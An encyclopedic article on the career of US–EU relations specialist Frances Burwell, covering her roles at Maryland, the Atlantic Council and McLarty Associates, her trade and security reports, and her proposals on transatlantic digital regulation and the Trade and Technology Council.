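# Frances Burwell: her career and her work on US–EU relations and technology policy

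## Education, posts and advisory roles

Frances G. Burwell is an American specialist in relations between the United States and the European Union (EU). For more than twenty years she has worked at or with the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. She directed its programme on transatlantic relations and was a vice president until January 2017. She is now a distinguished fellow at its Europe Center and advises clients on the EU at McLarty Associates, a Washington consultancy. Her earlier publications dealt mostly with trade, NATO and counterterrorism, while many recent ones deal with technology rules.

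Christian Herter, a former secretary of state, and William Clayton, a former under secretary, founded the Atlantic Council in 1961 to encourage the cooperation between North America and Europe that had begun after the Second World War. In its early years it published policy papers, polled Europeans and Americans on their attitudes to that cooperation, and argued for free trade across the Atlantic. The historian Melvin Small thought its real strength then was its connections, because it gave leaders from both sides a place to meet informally. The Council has since grown to sixteen centers and programmes, several of which cover other parts of the world. It has no official powers. Its staff and fellows write reports, run conferences and testify before Congress, and Burwell has mostly done such work there.

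Washington deals with the EU as a single partner in trade. The member states form a customs union, which means they charge the same tariffs at their outer border and goods move freely inside it. If Ireland could cut its own tariff on American cars, importers would land the cars there and ship them on to the other members. The members have therefore handed trade policy to the EU, and the European Commission, its executive, negotiates for all of them on instructions from their governments.

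Burwell (2009) told a Senate subcommittee in *The Transatlantic Economy* that the division of powers is less clear outside trade. The Lisbon Treaty, which revised the EU's founding treaties and took effect that December, gave the European Parliament decision-making powers over trade and moved part of investment policy from member states to the EU. She expected the United States to find it easier to know whom to talk to about investment as a result. She said regulation was harder because the EU shares responsibility for it with its members, and the US federal government shares it with the states, so even working out who should take part in discussions could be "a real challenge".

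Four EU laws come up repeatedly in discussions of her later subject:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online platforms must handle illegal content and wider risks.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition rules on the largest digital platforms.
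- The AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence systems according to the risk they pose, and places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

All four can bind American companies that do business in Europe, so they concern people who study US–EU relations as well as lawyers in Brussels.

### Mount Holyoke, Oxford and Maryland

Burwell studied political science at Mount Holyoke College, where she took her BA, and then international relations at Oxford, where she took an MPhil. Her PhD, in government and politics, is from the University of Maryland. The subjects of her degrees come from *Frances G. Burwell*, her staff biography at the consultancy McLarty Associates. Her biographies do not give the years of her degrees, so it is unclear whether she finished the doctorate before or after she took the earliest jobs they list, which were also at Maryland.

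Burwell was executive director of the university's Center for International and Security Studies (CISSM) and founding executive director of Women in International Security (WIIS), an association that began inside the center. Her biographies do not describe her as a professor. Catherine McArdle Kelleher, a scholar of European security and also a Mount Holyoke graduate, was the founding head of both organizations.

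Nancy Gallagher's *Catherine McArdle Kelleher*, an appreciation written after Kelleher's death in February 2023, dates the center to 1985 and WIIS to 1987. *Remembering Catherine McArdle Kelleher* (2023), an obituary from MIT's Security Studies Program, dates the center to 1987 and WIIS to 1988. The 1987 date for WIIS has more support, since other accounts also give it.

The center was a response to the nuclear fears of the early 1980s. According to Gallagher, few academics then considered security policy a suitable subject for rigorous research, or wanted to risk their reputations by arguing with government officials. Kelleher sat on a committee that advised the large private foundations on how to change this. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation then gave start-up money for a network of university centers whose members would publish research and advise officials in confidence.

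The center at Maryland combined disciplines. Its early projects included work on defence spending with the economist Mancur Olson, a study of civil–military relations with two sociologists, and a critical evaluation of nuclear deterrence that involved an astronomer. Kelleher brought in serving military officers for a year at a time, partly so that civilian students could learn how the armed services were rethinking their role after the Cold War. According to MIT's Security Studies Program, the center was meant to be a place where government officials could seek independent advice.

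WIIS had a narrower purpose, which was to mentor younger women and help them find professional openings. Kelleher and a few other women who had earned doctorates in the 1960s felt that the field had opened to them briefly and then closed again. Gallagher recalls that when a conference organiser or hiring official included only men and blamed a lack of qualified women, members sent back a list of them.

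Laura Roskos (2004) gives the fullest outside account of WIIS in *Simultaneity and the Limits of Sisterhood in One Women's Membership Organization*. She interviewed board members, staff and alumnae in 2002 and 2003. By then WIIS offered a summer institute for graduate students, a job fair, networking and mentoring for young women already working in the field, and a media guide to established experts. After presidential elections it prepared binders of women's résumés for the incoming administration. It began taking members only in 1991 and grew from about 350 members in 1996 to nearly 1,200 in 2000.

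Roskos also describes the executive director's job at WIIS, though for a later period than Burwell's, after WIIS had moved to Georgetown University in August 2001. WIIS was not incorporated, and its staff were formally employees of the university that housed it. The executive director supervised them and was the named principal investigator on any grant. Burwell, as the first to hold the post, would have run a smaller, less established organization. Her biographies do not say how long she stayed in either Maryland job.

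Gallagher, who held a WIIS fellowship in 1995, credits the association with giving many women now in senior security posts their confidence and practical skills. Roskos thought it served individual careers at the expense of larger aims. WIIS took no positions on policy, and she argued that it could have used its many expert members to develop alternatives to existing policy. Neither writer had figures on how WIIS affected its members' careers, and its leaders told Roskos they wanted a way to measure this.

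### At the Atlantic Council

Burwell's biographies also don't give the year she joined the Council. She was there by November 2004, when *The Transatlantic Economy in 2020* (Cutter, Stern and colleagues, 2004) named her as project director. Two co-chairs, one from an investment firm and the other from a consultancy, led the paper's working group, which had twenty-two other members from banks, law firms, universities, trade associations and the press. The group heard outside economists, held a special session with European commentators, and agreed on a text that a rapporteur had drafted. Members who disagreed could put their objections in an annex. A project director in this arrangement organises other people's expertise, so such a report does not necessarily give Burwell's own view on every point.

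At about the same time, Burwell advised on an independent review of how the EU and the United States conducted their dialogue. The European Commission put out the tender for the review in 2004. *Review of the Framework for Relations*, by Peterson, Doherty and colleagues, lists "Dr. Fran Burwell" of the Atlantic Council among six expert advisors. The team studied archives and interviewed people involved in the New Transatlantic Agenda, the 1995 agreement that set up most of the regular meetings between the two sides. The review's executive summary ends with a plan to relaunch those meetings under a new name.

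Her titles at the Atlantic Council changed several times. She directed the Program on Transatlantic Relations and served as interim director of the Global Business and Economics Program, but the Council's biography doesn't date either post. McLarty Associates says she led the transatlantic programme before serving as vice president from 2008 to 2016, with responsibility for "European Union and Special Initiatives". However, an older biography at HuffPost, where she contributed articles, lists her as both vice president and programme director, and her Senate testimony of December 2009 lists her as vice president and director for transatlantic programs and studies. She most likely kept the programme after her promotion and acquired the "European Union and Special Initiatives" title later. The Council lists her as vice president until January 2017, which is consistent with McLarty's end date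 of 2016 if she left around the turn of the year.

During those years she also organised the Wrocław Global Forum, an annual conference in Poland that ran from 2010 to 2016. It was the Council's main European conference and the European venue for its Freedom Awards. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *BURWELL Frances* calls her the forum's principal organiser on the American side, and McLarty Associates describes her as one of its leading initiators.

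She has been a distinguished fellow since 2017 and still runs a programme, the Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative, which works on US–EU digital policy. The fields listed in her biographies have also shifted toward digital policy. Her HuffPost biography lists US–EU relations, the EU's foreign and defence policies, and a range of economic and political issues. Her McLarty Associates biography lists the digital economy and privacy first, followed by energy, trade and investment, security cooperation and EU institutions.

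Citizendium's wiki entry *Fran Burwell/Definition* also describes Burwell as a vice president of the Atlantic Treaty Association, an international body to which the Atlantic Council belongs. Neither the Council nor McLarty Associates mentions this post, so it remains unconfirmed.

### Consulting, advisory work and money

McLarty Associates advises clients on international affairs, and Burwell works on the EU and its relations with the United States. She may have known people at the firm before she worked there. Peter Rashish, the rapporteur of the 2004 project, and one member of its working group came from the consultancy, which was then called Kissinger McLarty Associates.

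Burwell's title at McLarty Associates differs between biographies, which can be roughly ordered by the publications they list. She is a "senior adviser" in the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's biography, whose newest listed report is from 2018, and in the World Economic Forum's *Frances Burwell*. *Frances Burwell* from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, calls her a "senior director" and lists as her latest report one that she addressed to the Biden administration. By March 2024 the firm's own biography, *Frances G. Burwell*, gave her title as "managing director", and its web page now adds "head of research".

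In January 2026, the Atlantic Council biography still listed Burwell as a "senior director" at McLarty Associates. Her employer is the better authority on her job title, so McLarty's "managing director and head of research" is probably correct and the Council's biography out of date. McLarty Associates makes a similar error about her fellowship, which it attaches to the Council's "Future Europe Initiative". The Council itself places her at the Europe Center.

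She also sits on the advisory board of Allied for Startups, a network of associations that lobbies governments on behalf of young technology companies. She probably joined after 2018, since the biography from around that year does not mention it. The group's entry for her, *Fran Burwell*, lists her degrees, posts and reports, but does not explain what advisory board members do, whether they are paid, or who funds the group. Start-ups and very large platforms can want different things from a law such as the DMA, so a reader would need to know who funds the network to judge which interest it represents.

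The Atlantic Council is a nonprofit organisation that calls itself nonpartisan and is by charter independent of the US government and NATO. Foundations, companies, individuals and governments fund it. Facebook and the British government were its leading donors in 2018, and each gave more than $1 million in 2021. Eric Lipton reported in the *New York Times* in 2014 that more than twenty-five foreign governments had given money to the Council since 2008. He wrote that the work of think tanks with such funding typically matched the donors' agendas. In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, counted almost $21 million from foreign governments to the Council between 2019 and 2023, the most it had recorded for any US think tank.

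The Council responds to such concerns by separating the sponsor from the text. The foreword to the study by Cutter and colleagues is an early example from Burwell's own work. It acknowledges two sponsors, the German Marshall Fund of the United States and the European Commission, and states that "they bear no responsibility for its recommendations". It adds that the conclusions are a consensus of the members' individual views and do not necessarily represent those of any organisation. The Commission had thus helped to pay for a study of a relationship to which it was a party. Such a disclaimer shows readers who paid and who takes responsibility, but not whether a sponsor's interests affected the choice of question.

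Burwell writes about EU policy for the Council and advises paying clients on the EU at McLarty Associates. She also has a seat with a start-up lobby while writing about laws that affect start-ups. Facebook, a major donor to the Council, belongs to a company subject to both the DSA and the DMA. None of this is evidence that a client or donor shaped her findings, and combining a fellowship with consulting is common in Washington. Her biographies disclose the positions but do not name her clients, so outsiders cannot check whether a report concerned the business of someone she was advising.

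## From strategic partnership to separate deals between the United States and the EU

For most of her career, Burwell argued that the United States should treat the EU as a strategic partner. In March 2025, she advised European leaders to stop relying on that idea and negotiate separate deals with Washington.

In *Shoulder to Shoulder*, Hamilton and Burwell (2009) defined a strategic partnership by what the two sides would do together. They would continuously share their assessments of vital issues and identify longer-term challenges while dealing with immediate demands. They would then rank those challenges and commit their full resources to common or complementary responses. Such a relationship carries over from one issue to the next, so each side has a reason to want the other to be strong.

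A military alliance is narrower and more binding than a strategic partnership. NATO's members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and they keep joint commands and war plans to carry out that promise. The United States has no such treaty with the EU, and some EU members do not belong to NATO.

In a transactional relationship, each side judges every bargain by what it gains at the time. For example, the United States might lower a tariff because the EU agrees to buy more gas, but neither side would get credit for its concession in the next negotiation.

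### Security and international law, 1999–2007

*The United States and Europe in the global arena* (Burwell and Daalder, 1999) is a collection of essays on when transatlantic cooperation succeeds and when it fails. Burwell was then executive director of the Maryland center, and Ivo Daalder, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, later became US ambassador to NATO. The Soviet threat no longer gave the United States and Europe an automatic reason to act together, so Burwell and Daalder looked for other conditions that might lead them to cooperate in areas such as weapons proliferation, "rogue" states and the global economy.

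Three Atlantic Council reports then dealt with particular disputes. HuffPost calls Burwell the "principal author or rapporteur" of all three, and two of them present a delegation's consensus.

The first delegation went to Brussels and The Hague in July 2004. *The Post 9/11 Partnership* (Aaron, Beauchesne and colleagues, 2004), which Burwell wrote with five co-authors, called cooperation against terrorism a success, although the two sides understood the problem differently. Many US officials wanted to eradicate terrorism and saw military force as a suitable tool. Europeans, with long experience of terrorism at home, tended to see it as a crime that governments could limit but probably never eliminate.

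Some of the hardest disputes concerned personal data, especially the passenger records that US authorities wanted from airlines. Aaron and colleagues, including Burwell, recommended general rules on when to delete the records, how to share them with third parties, and how people could challenge information about themselves. Burwell was working on transatlantic data and privacy more than a decade before the GDPR took effect.

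A second delegation visited Paris, London and Brussels in 2005 to study how NATO and the EU worked together. In *Transatlantic Transformation*, Burwell, Gompert and colleagues (2006) concluded that the EU lacked the deployable forces for even a medium-sized war, and that NATO needed the EU's civilian staff and reconstruction money once the fighting stopped. The Berlin Plus arrangement already let the EU borrow NATO assets for its own operations, but Burwell and her colleagues thought it too narrow for missions that combined combat with reconstruction. They wanted the two organisations to plan and rehearse such missions together.

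They also proposed that the United States respect its allies' judgement when those allies wanted the EU to lead an operation. In return, the allies would support NATO leading any operation that needed a large and sustained American role. Washington would also accept that the EU could launch operations without American agreement, and Europeans would help to modernise NATO's forces. These bargains made sense only if both sides expected to keep working together for years.

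The last of these exchanges was a lot to ask of Washington. According to Bergmann (2025), in *The Transatlantic Alliance in the Age of Trump*, US administrations had long opposed an EU role in defence because Europe's dependence gave the United States ready-made partners and a great deal of influence.

The third report was the Atlantic Council's *Law & the Lone Superpower* (2007), which Burwell wrote with William H. Taft IV, a former legal adviser to the State Department. It began with the controversy over allegations, which Europeans learned of in 2006, that the United States had moved terrorism suspects from Europe to prisons in Afghanistan and elsewhere, a practice known as rendition, and had set up secret prisons in some European countries. The report called for a new transatlantic consensus on international law. Two years later Hamilton and Burwell called for closing the prisons at Guantánamo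 and Bagram as soon as possible, and for joint guidelines on how to detain and treat terrorists whose acts cross borders.

### *Shoulder to Shoulder*

Three American and five European think tanks took part in the 2009 project, which held six conferences. The preface to the project's report attributes the views to the two lead authors alone, so the report is a better guide to Burwell's own position than the delegation reports are.

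Hamilton and Burwell thought the US–EU relationship was important but did not yet meet their definition of strategic. NATO had linked the United States to Europe for decades, but Washington had no equivalent link with the EU, even though European governments increasingly used the EU to coordinate their policies. Regular US–EU meetings produced long lists of topics but few results, and American presidents strongly disliked the summits.

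Hamilton and Burwell's central argument was that a weak Europe was a more practical danger to American interests than a united Europe that might become a rival, because a weak Europe would leave the United States to act alone or look elsewhere for help. Some people in Washington feared such a rival and were tempted to play Europe's members off against each other. Hamilton and Burwell warned that American hostility would strengthen those Europeans who wanted the EU to be a counterweight to the United States. They also criticised Europe for acting slowly, struggling to agree on a common position and often substituting process for policy.

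The report contains ten initiatives. Four of them show its range:

- A solidarity pledge, in which each side would promise to help the other after a terrorist attack or a disaster. This would be a political declaration, without the force of a treaty.
- A transatlantic market without barriers, starting with an agreement to abolish tariffs on industrial and agricultural goods.
- Joint planning for civilian missions in countries at risk of conflict or recovering from it.
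- A more open defence market, with looser American export controls and no European preference for European suppliers.

The other six concerned global economic governance, energy, Europe's eastern neighbours, weapons of mass destruction, development aid and the Atlantic basin. The paper also proposed a permanent joint staff in Washington and Brussels, and an office for Congress in Brussels.

Burwell took the economic proposals to Congress in December 2009, when she explained in Senate testimony why a tariff agreement could be both easy and useful. Most tariffs across the Atlantic were already low. About two-thirds of the trade took place inside companies that shipped parts between their own plants, so a tariff often just raised a manufacturer's costs. She thought American unions would probably accept an agreement limited to goods. Farmers on both sides would keep a good deal of protection,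 since other barriers mattered more to them than tariffs.

Regulation was the larger obstacle. Burwell proposed that regulators identify rules with essentially the same purpose and effect, so that a product approved on one side of the Atlantic could be sold on the other. Either regulator could withdraw this automatic approval.

The following summer, Burwell (2010) told a House subcommittee in *Enhancing U.S.-EU Trade Relations* that disputes such as those over hormones in beef and chlorine-washed chicken affected, by some estimates, as little as three percent of the transatlantic economy. She regarded them as normal between two markets that mattered so much to each other, and said governments had the right to set standards for products that reached their citizens. Her main complaint was that Congress and the European Parliament had no strong working relationship, although both passed laws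 that created barriers for the other side.

In 2013 the two sides opened talks on a much broader agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, but they had not finished it when Donald Trump first took office in 2017.

### The case for separate deals

Burwell (2025) wrote *The art of the transatlantic deal* for European leaders at the start of Trump's second term. On 10 February he had ordered new steel and aluminium tariffs from 12 March, and she saw the weeks between as a chance to negotiate.

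Burwell expected the Trump administration to treat its European allies as rival negotiators and to value them for the material benefits they offered. Trump had long said that the EU was set up to take advantage of the United States. In his first term he had suggested a trade deal with Germany alone, until Angela Merkel told him repeatedly that only the EU could negotiate one. Burwell therefore expected him to try to divide the member states, since small countries are easier to bargain with than a large bloc.

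She then argued that Trump's transactional approach would outlast him. His victory had strengthened isolationist and nationalist forces that would be important "for some years to come", so Europe should not wait for the old consensus to return. The evidence for this is weaker, because she acknowledged polls in which many Americans supported NATO and aid to Ukraine, and she thought voters may not have fully understood what tariffs would mean. Trump won on the economy, which shows that voters would tolerate a transactional foreign policy, but not that they would keep choosing one. Bergmann gives her some support, since he thought Europe had become an afterthought in Washington even before Trump returned.

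If both premises hold, a single agreement cannot restore the old relationship, and the EU needs a series of deals and the strength to negotiate them. Burwell thought that strength depended mainly on faster economic growth, unity among the members and a clear idea of what Europe wanted. The EU also had to be able to retaliate, because few people in Washington took its capacity to do so seriously. But she was cautious about retaliatory tariffs, which would raise prices in Europe and might only anger Trump, so she wanted any such tariffs to be part of a larger deal.

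Burwell used "strategic partnership" differently in 2025 than in 2009. In 2009, she and Hamilton said that the US–EU relationship was not yet strategic, and the phrase described a goal for the United States and the EU. In 2025, she wrote of a strategic partnership that had been central to transatlantic relations for seventy years, with the United States as Europe's protector. This later use included NATO and the whole postwar relationship.

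The deal had to address the trade deficit, Trump's main complaint. In 2023 the United States bought $202 billion more in goods from the EU than it sold there. A surplus in services reduced the overall deficit to $125 billion. In her Senate testimony, Burwell gave the overall deficit for 2008 as $54 billion, although the EU then still included Britain.

Burwell proposed four main terms:

- **Tariffs in general:** neither side would impose new ones while talks continued, and the United States would hold off on steel and aluminium. Trump and Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, had reached a similar understanding in 2018.
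- **Cars:** the EU would cut its tariff on passenger vehicles from 10 percent to the American level of 2.5 percent.
- **Gas:** the EU would promise continued growth in imports of American liquefied natural gas, and the two sides would discuss how to keep new European methane rules from blocking them.
- **Arms:** the EU would set out how much it and its members planned to spend on American equipment over the next two to four years, and would not discriminate against US defence firms established in Europe.

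She expected the lower car tariff to be mostly a gesture. In 2023 the EU imported about €10 billion of vehicles from the United States and exported about €40 billion, and large American cars do not sell well in Europe. She did not explain how the EU would offer the lower rate to the United States alone. World Trade Organization rules normally require a member to charge all other members the same tariff, except those with which it has a trade agreement.

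American exports of liquefied gas to Europe had already roughly tripled between 2021 and 2023, from 18.9 to 56.3 billion cubic metres. Later deals could cover critical minerals, digital trade, and relief for American companies from European rules on deforestation and supply chains.

Burwell acknowledged that the EU might give more than it got, but argued that Europe was going to buy American gas and weapons anyway. In her view, European industry would gain overall if a lower car tariff also kept punitive tariffs off European steel.

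This reply shows that the offer required little of Europe, which also made it a weak bargaining tool. A negotiator who knows that Europe will buy the gas anyway has little reason to make concessions in return. The plan depended on Trump valuing an agreement he could announce. There was some precedent for this, since he had greeted a modest deal on beef exports with enthusiasm in 2019.

### Bergmann's doubts

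A month before Burwell's report, Bergmann, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, considered a more ambitious exchange, though he thought it highly unlikely. In this "grand bargain", Europe would buy more gas and arms and make trade concessions, and the United States would maintain its security commitment and keep relations fairly calm.

His main reason was that the administration wanted both to win concessions from Europe and to hand it responsibility for its own defence. Washington could not easily do both, because the security guarantee is useful as leverage only while it remains credible. He also compared Europe's security to a hostage that is never released, because if the EU changed its technology laws to keep American troops, the United States could make the same threat over trade the following year.

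Burwell's proposal avoids much of this because it does not ask for a security guarantee. Two of his other arguments do apply to it, and the first is about trust. Burwell mainly wanted Trump to promise no new tariffs, but he had threatened tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite having negotiated a trade agreement with both. Burwell herself warned that after any deal Washington's calculation of Europe's value would "begin again the next day".

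The second argument is that the Commission can make promises for Europe on trade but not on defence, which belongs to the member states and NATO. The EU could therefore offer lower car tariffs much more easily than it could guarantee arms purchases, which national governments decide.

Bergmann was also more confident about European leverage. The EU can retaliate on trade without unanimous agreement among its members. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which it had never used, would also allow it to restrict investment or suspend intellectual property rights. He cited an estimate by Martin Sandbu of the *Financial Times* that Germany and Italy would directly lose about 3 percent of their national income if all their exports to the United States stopped, a loss comparable to a bad recession. Bergmann thought the costs to both sides might eventually produce a détente, in which they agreed to tolerate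 each other.

### The 2025 trade deal

Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a framework agreement in Scotland on 27 July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. Much of what the EU offered was on Burwell's list. The EU intended to abolish tariffs on all American industrial goods, which went further than the 2.5 percent she had suggested for cars. It expected to buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028 and planned to buy substantially more American military equipment. It also promised to address American concerns about its deforestation and supply-chain rules, which she had suggested leaving to later deals.

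The EU got much less in return than she had hoped. The United States set a 15 percent tariff on most European goods and extended that rate to cars once the EU had begun to legislate for its own tariff cuts. The rate was lower than Trump had threatened but far above the 2.5 percent that European cars had faced before 2025. Tariffs on steel and aluminium remained at 50 percent, with only a promise to consider quotas at lower rates. Because the EU suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had prepared, the deal does not settle whether Burwell's caution about retaliation or Bergmann's confidence in it was better founded.

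On 25 August, four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or with rules on digital services and markets. He did not name the EU, but the description fitted the DSA and the DMA. The joint statement had not required the EU to repeal either law, but Trump was now using access to the American market to press for changes in European technology law. This new demand came about as quickly as Burwell had warned.

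## A shared digital market and the forums to manage it

When Trump threatened tariffs over European technology rules in August 2025, Burwell had been writing about such rules as a trade problem for at least seven years. She came to the subject through her work on the transatlantic economy. She had already told Congress that regulation was a larger obstacle to transatlantic trade than tariffs, and in the Atlantic Council's *Engaging Europe* (2020) she applied the same point to digital trade. In 2018 the United States sold the EU $188 billion of services that companies delivered, or could have delivered, over computer networks, ten times what it sold China. European rules on personal data or online platforms could therefore affect a part of transatlantic trade in which the United States had a surplus of about $81 billion.

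The Atlantic Council established the Transatlantic Digital Marketplace Initiative in 2015, and Burwell was directing it by May 2018. The Initiative publishes reports, holds public and off-the-record discussions between American and European officials, and runs simulations that introduce national security experts to digital policy.

An Atlantic Council task force worked on the same subject at about the same time. Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, and William Kennard, a former US ambassador to the EU, chaired it, and Tyson Barker wrote its report, which appeared in April 2016. The Initiative had already begun, so the report cannot have prompted it, although the task force may have started work earlier. Agence Europe's *20 Atlantic Council recommendations for integrated transatlantic market* (2016) lists a high-level EU–US digital council among the proposals, two years before Burwell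 made a similar one. In ITIF's *Transatlantic Digital Cooperation Will Require Hard Debates* (2016), a task force member from that think tank praised parts of the report but explained that five members, including the writer, had not endorsed it.

### What a transatlantic digital market means

In *Building a Transatlantic Digital Marketplace*, Barker called for a "transatlantic digital single market", a term that suggests more unity than the United States and the EU were likely to achieve. A single market, as the EU uses the term, has one set of rules. The Commission began work on a Digital Single Market in 2015 to replace twenty-eight national regimes with one European rule book. EU institutions can make law for all the members, but no institution can make law for the EU and the United States together.

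Burwell's transatlantic digital market is a looser one, in which firms, services and data cross the Atlantic under rules that differ but can work together. Under the 2016 Privacy Shield, for example, American and European privacy laws remained different, but an American company could certify that it handled Europeans' data to European standards and then bring the data to the United States. Burwell (2022), in *Chasing Transatlantic Alignment on Digital Issues*, called the US–EU digital marketplace the largest and most productive in the world, but observed that the two sides' approaches to regulating it were much less integrated.

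Such a market works only while each side accepts the other's safeguards. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected American safeguards twice, striking down the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020.

### Proposals to two administrations

In *Making America First in the Digital Economy*, Burwell (2018) urged an administration that disliked regulation to work with the EU. The United States had the world's leading technology companies, but the EU was ahead in regulating them. Multinational companies often find it easier to follow European rules everywhere than to operate differently in each country, so decisions in Brussels could change what American firms did at home.

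Her remedy was for Washington to engage early, because the EU's institutions and members seldom reopen a law for an outsider once they have agreed on it. She expected some Americans to object that people who wanted less regulation should stay away from a regulator's agenda. She replied that one EU law often replaced differing national laws and so made the market more open, and that the EU would regulate regardless of what Washington did.

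The report described six areas of dispute: privacy, competition, taxes, data flows, copyright, and terrorist content and hate speech. Burwell did not suggest tackling all of these directly. She preferred to start where the two sides had not yet fixed their positions:

- Manufacturers sold the same internet-connected devices on both sides of the Atlantic, so she wanted compatible security standards for them.
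- Police needed electronic evidence from companies abroad, and requests between governments were slow. She favoured an agreement on faster access, with strong privacy protections.
- Blockchain, a technology for recording transactions, still had little regulation. She wanted the two sides to coordinate before they wrote competing rules.
- Small firms could reach foreign customers online, so she proposed simple common rules on matters such as electronic signatures and contracts.
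- Competition authorities broadly agreed on their principles but not on how to apply them to digital companies, and she wanted them to discuss this.

Her last proposal was a US–EU Digital Council. One chair would work in the White House and the other for the president of the Commission, because only people at that level could bring all the relevant departments together.

Google helped fund the report, which is a reason to read its pages on competition with care. The Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Burwell doubted that the practice had reduced competition from other online retailers. But she rejected the claim that the Commission singled out American companies. Of the 358 companies involved in the Commission's antitrust and cartel decisions between 2010 and 2016, 46 were based in the United States, and many of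 the complaints against American technology firms came from American rivals.

The Atlantic Council held a launch event for the report, which was written for the Trump administration. The EU's ambassador gave the keynote, and Abigail Slater, a White House technology adviser, joined the panel.

By December 2020 the problem had become urgent. The Commission had just proposed the DSA and the DMA, while the incoming Biden administration had no settled digital policy and would need months to appoint the people to make one. In *Engaging Europe*, Burwell told it to decide quickly what it wanted, propose a Digital Council, and talk directly to the EU's member governments as well as to Brussels. A majority of those governments had to approve EU laws, and some of them had their own views on how much to regulate. She then took up particular disputes:

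- **Data transfers:** the court had struck down the Privacy Shield because Europeans lacked protection from American surveillance and a proper way to seek redress. Burwell wanted the administration to create a new complaints procedure and, in the longer run, to support a federal privacy law, since any new arrangement would end up in court as well.
- **Platform rules:** most of the companies that the DMA would cover were likely to be American. She proposed regular consultation on digital competition to guard against discrimination, but did not expect the two sides to adopt the same rules soon.
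- **Digital taxes:** France and several other countries had begun to tax the local revenue of digital companies that had no physical presence there, and Washington had threatened tariffs in response. She recommended a multilateral agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, because the alternative was a growing number of uncoordinated taxes.
- **Artificial intelligence:** the EU was planning rules based on its own values, and she thought a jointly developed approach would be better. She suggested a dialogue on security standards, transfers of technology and data, and perhaps reviews of investment in very sensitive areas.
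- **Disinformation:** Europe and the United States shared the problem, so she proposed a forum where platforms, think tanks and other organisations could compare what had worked.

In March 2021 she discussed the two platform laws in a Wilson Center article, "Regulating Platforms the EU Way? The DSA and DMA in Transatlantic Context". According to the Atlantic Council's summary, she argued that both laws, despite their differences, raised important questions about the EU and the United States.

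### The Digital Council and the Trade and Technology Council

The Commission proposed the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in December 2020. Burwell had already called for a high-level digital forum, but nothing shows that the Commission took the idea from her, and she treated the TTC as the EU's proposal. She also thought it too narrow, warning in *Proposal for a US-EU Digital Council* (Burwell 2021) that data transfers, platform regulation and digital taxes would still be "searching for a home".

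She knew that another forum might achieve little. Earlier US–EU dialogues for consumers, legislators and businesses had gone dormant, and she blamed weak commitment from leaders, rivalry between departments and the difficulty of the subjects. Her Digital Council would therefore need senior members who could make other agencies follow up on its work. It would leave technical negotiations to specialists but check their progress, and hear from legislators, companies and consumers.

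She also wanted the members to discuss their sharpest disagreements. If one forum covered every digital issue, a government could give way on one in return for a concession on another. This reasoning is partly at odds with her advice five months earlier to keep the Digital Council apart from long-standing trade disputes. Separation would stop an old dispute over aircraft subsidies from disrupting talks about data, but would also leave negotiators with fewer concessions to exchange.

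The Biden administration accepted the Commission's proposal in spring 2021, and the TTC first met in Pittsburgh that September. It resembled Burwell's Digital Council in membership but differed in scope.

| | Burwell's Digital Council | Trade and Technology Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and a senior White House official; the Commission's digital chief and other commissioners | The secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative; the Commission's vice presidents for digital policy and trade |
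| Remit | All digital issues, including data transfers, platform rules and taxes | Trade and technology, through ten working groups |
| Powers | Guidance to other bodies and pressure on agencies to act; probably no formal decisions | Joint statements and plans without legal force; each side kept control of its own regulation |

Chatham House's *What is the TTC?* (2022) explains that the two governments handled competition policy and the new data transfer agreement outside the TTC. Burwell had wanted both in the same forum. The TTC's legal powers were closer to what she had wanted. In *The EU-US Transatlantic Trade and Technology Council*, Fahey describes the TTC's structures as soft law, meaning commitments that no court can enforce, and Burwell had not asked for much more. She had wanted a stronger link to the White House, because no American department could give orders to independent regulators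 such as the Federal Trade Commission.

Even some critics of European regulation supported the TTC. ITIF's *Advancing U.S. Goals in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2021) called such an initiative "sorely needed", but urged American negotiators to decide first how closely they wanted US and EU rules to match.

### Her assessment of the TTC

*The US-EU Trade and Technology Council* (Burwell and Rodríguez, 2023) gave the TTC a mixed report on data and technology after three ministerial meetings. Burwell's co-author, Andrea G. Rodríguez, was the lead digital policy analyst at the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

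They counted the TTC's work on democracy and the internet as a success. It had endorsed the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a 2022 statement supporting an open and secure global network, and issued a joint statement on protecting human rights defenders online. The two sides also promised to study internet shutdowns. However, none of this required either side to pass a law or take any other specific action.

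Artificial intelligence was the other success. At College Park, Maryland, in December 2022, the TTC published a joint roadmap for evaluating AI systems and managing their risks. It outlined work on shared definitions, present and emerging risks, and technical standards, including a common collection of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness. Burwell and Rodríguez welcomed these steps but called them initial. Officials still had to agree on basic terms such as "risk", "harm" and "bias", and the roadmap supported cooperation on standards without committing anyone to it. The roadmap might also have come too late, since the EU was well on the way to defining risk for itself in the AI Act.

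The TTC made little progress on platform regulation. The Americans hoped to use it to influence the DSA and the DMA, but the EU would not let it affect legislation already in progress. The Commission had proposed both laws before the TTC existed, so by the argument Burwell made in 2018, the TTC came too late to influence them. The TTC also made little progress on data governance, because the EU had detailed rules and the United States had no settled policy.

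The TTC made little progress on other disputes. Ministers discussed European complaints about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with large subsidies for clean energy and electric cars, but a separate task force took over the issue. Most work on cybersecurity also happened elsewhere, although the TTC had started work on connected devices and on encryption that could withstand quantum computers. The two sides had moved closer on supply chains and export controls, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine.

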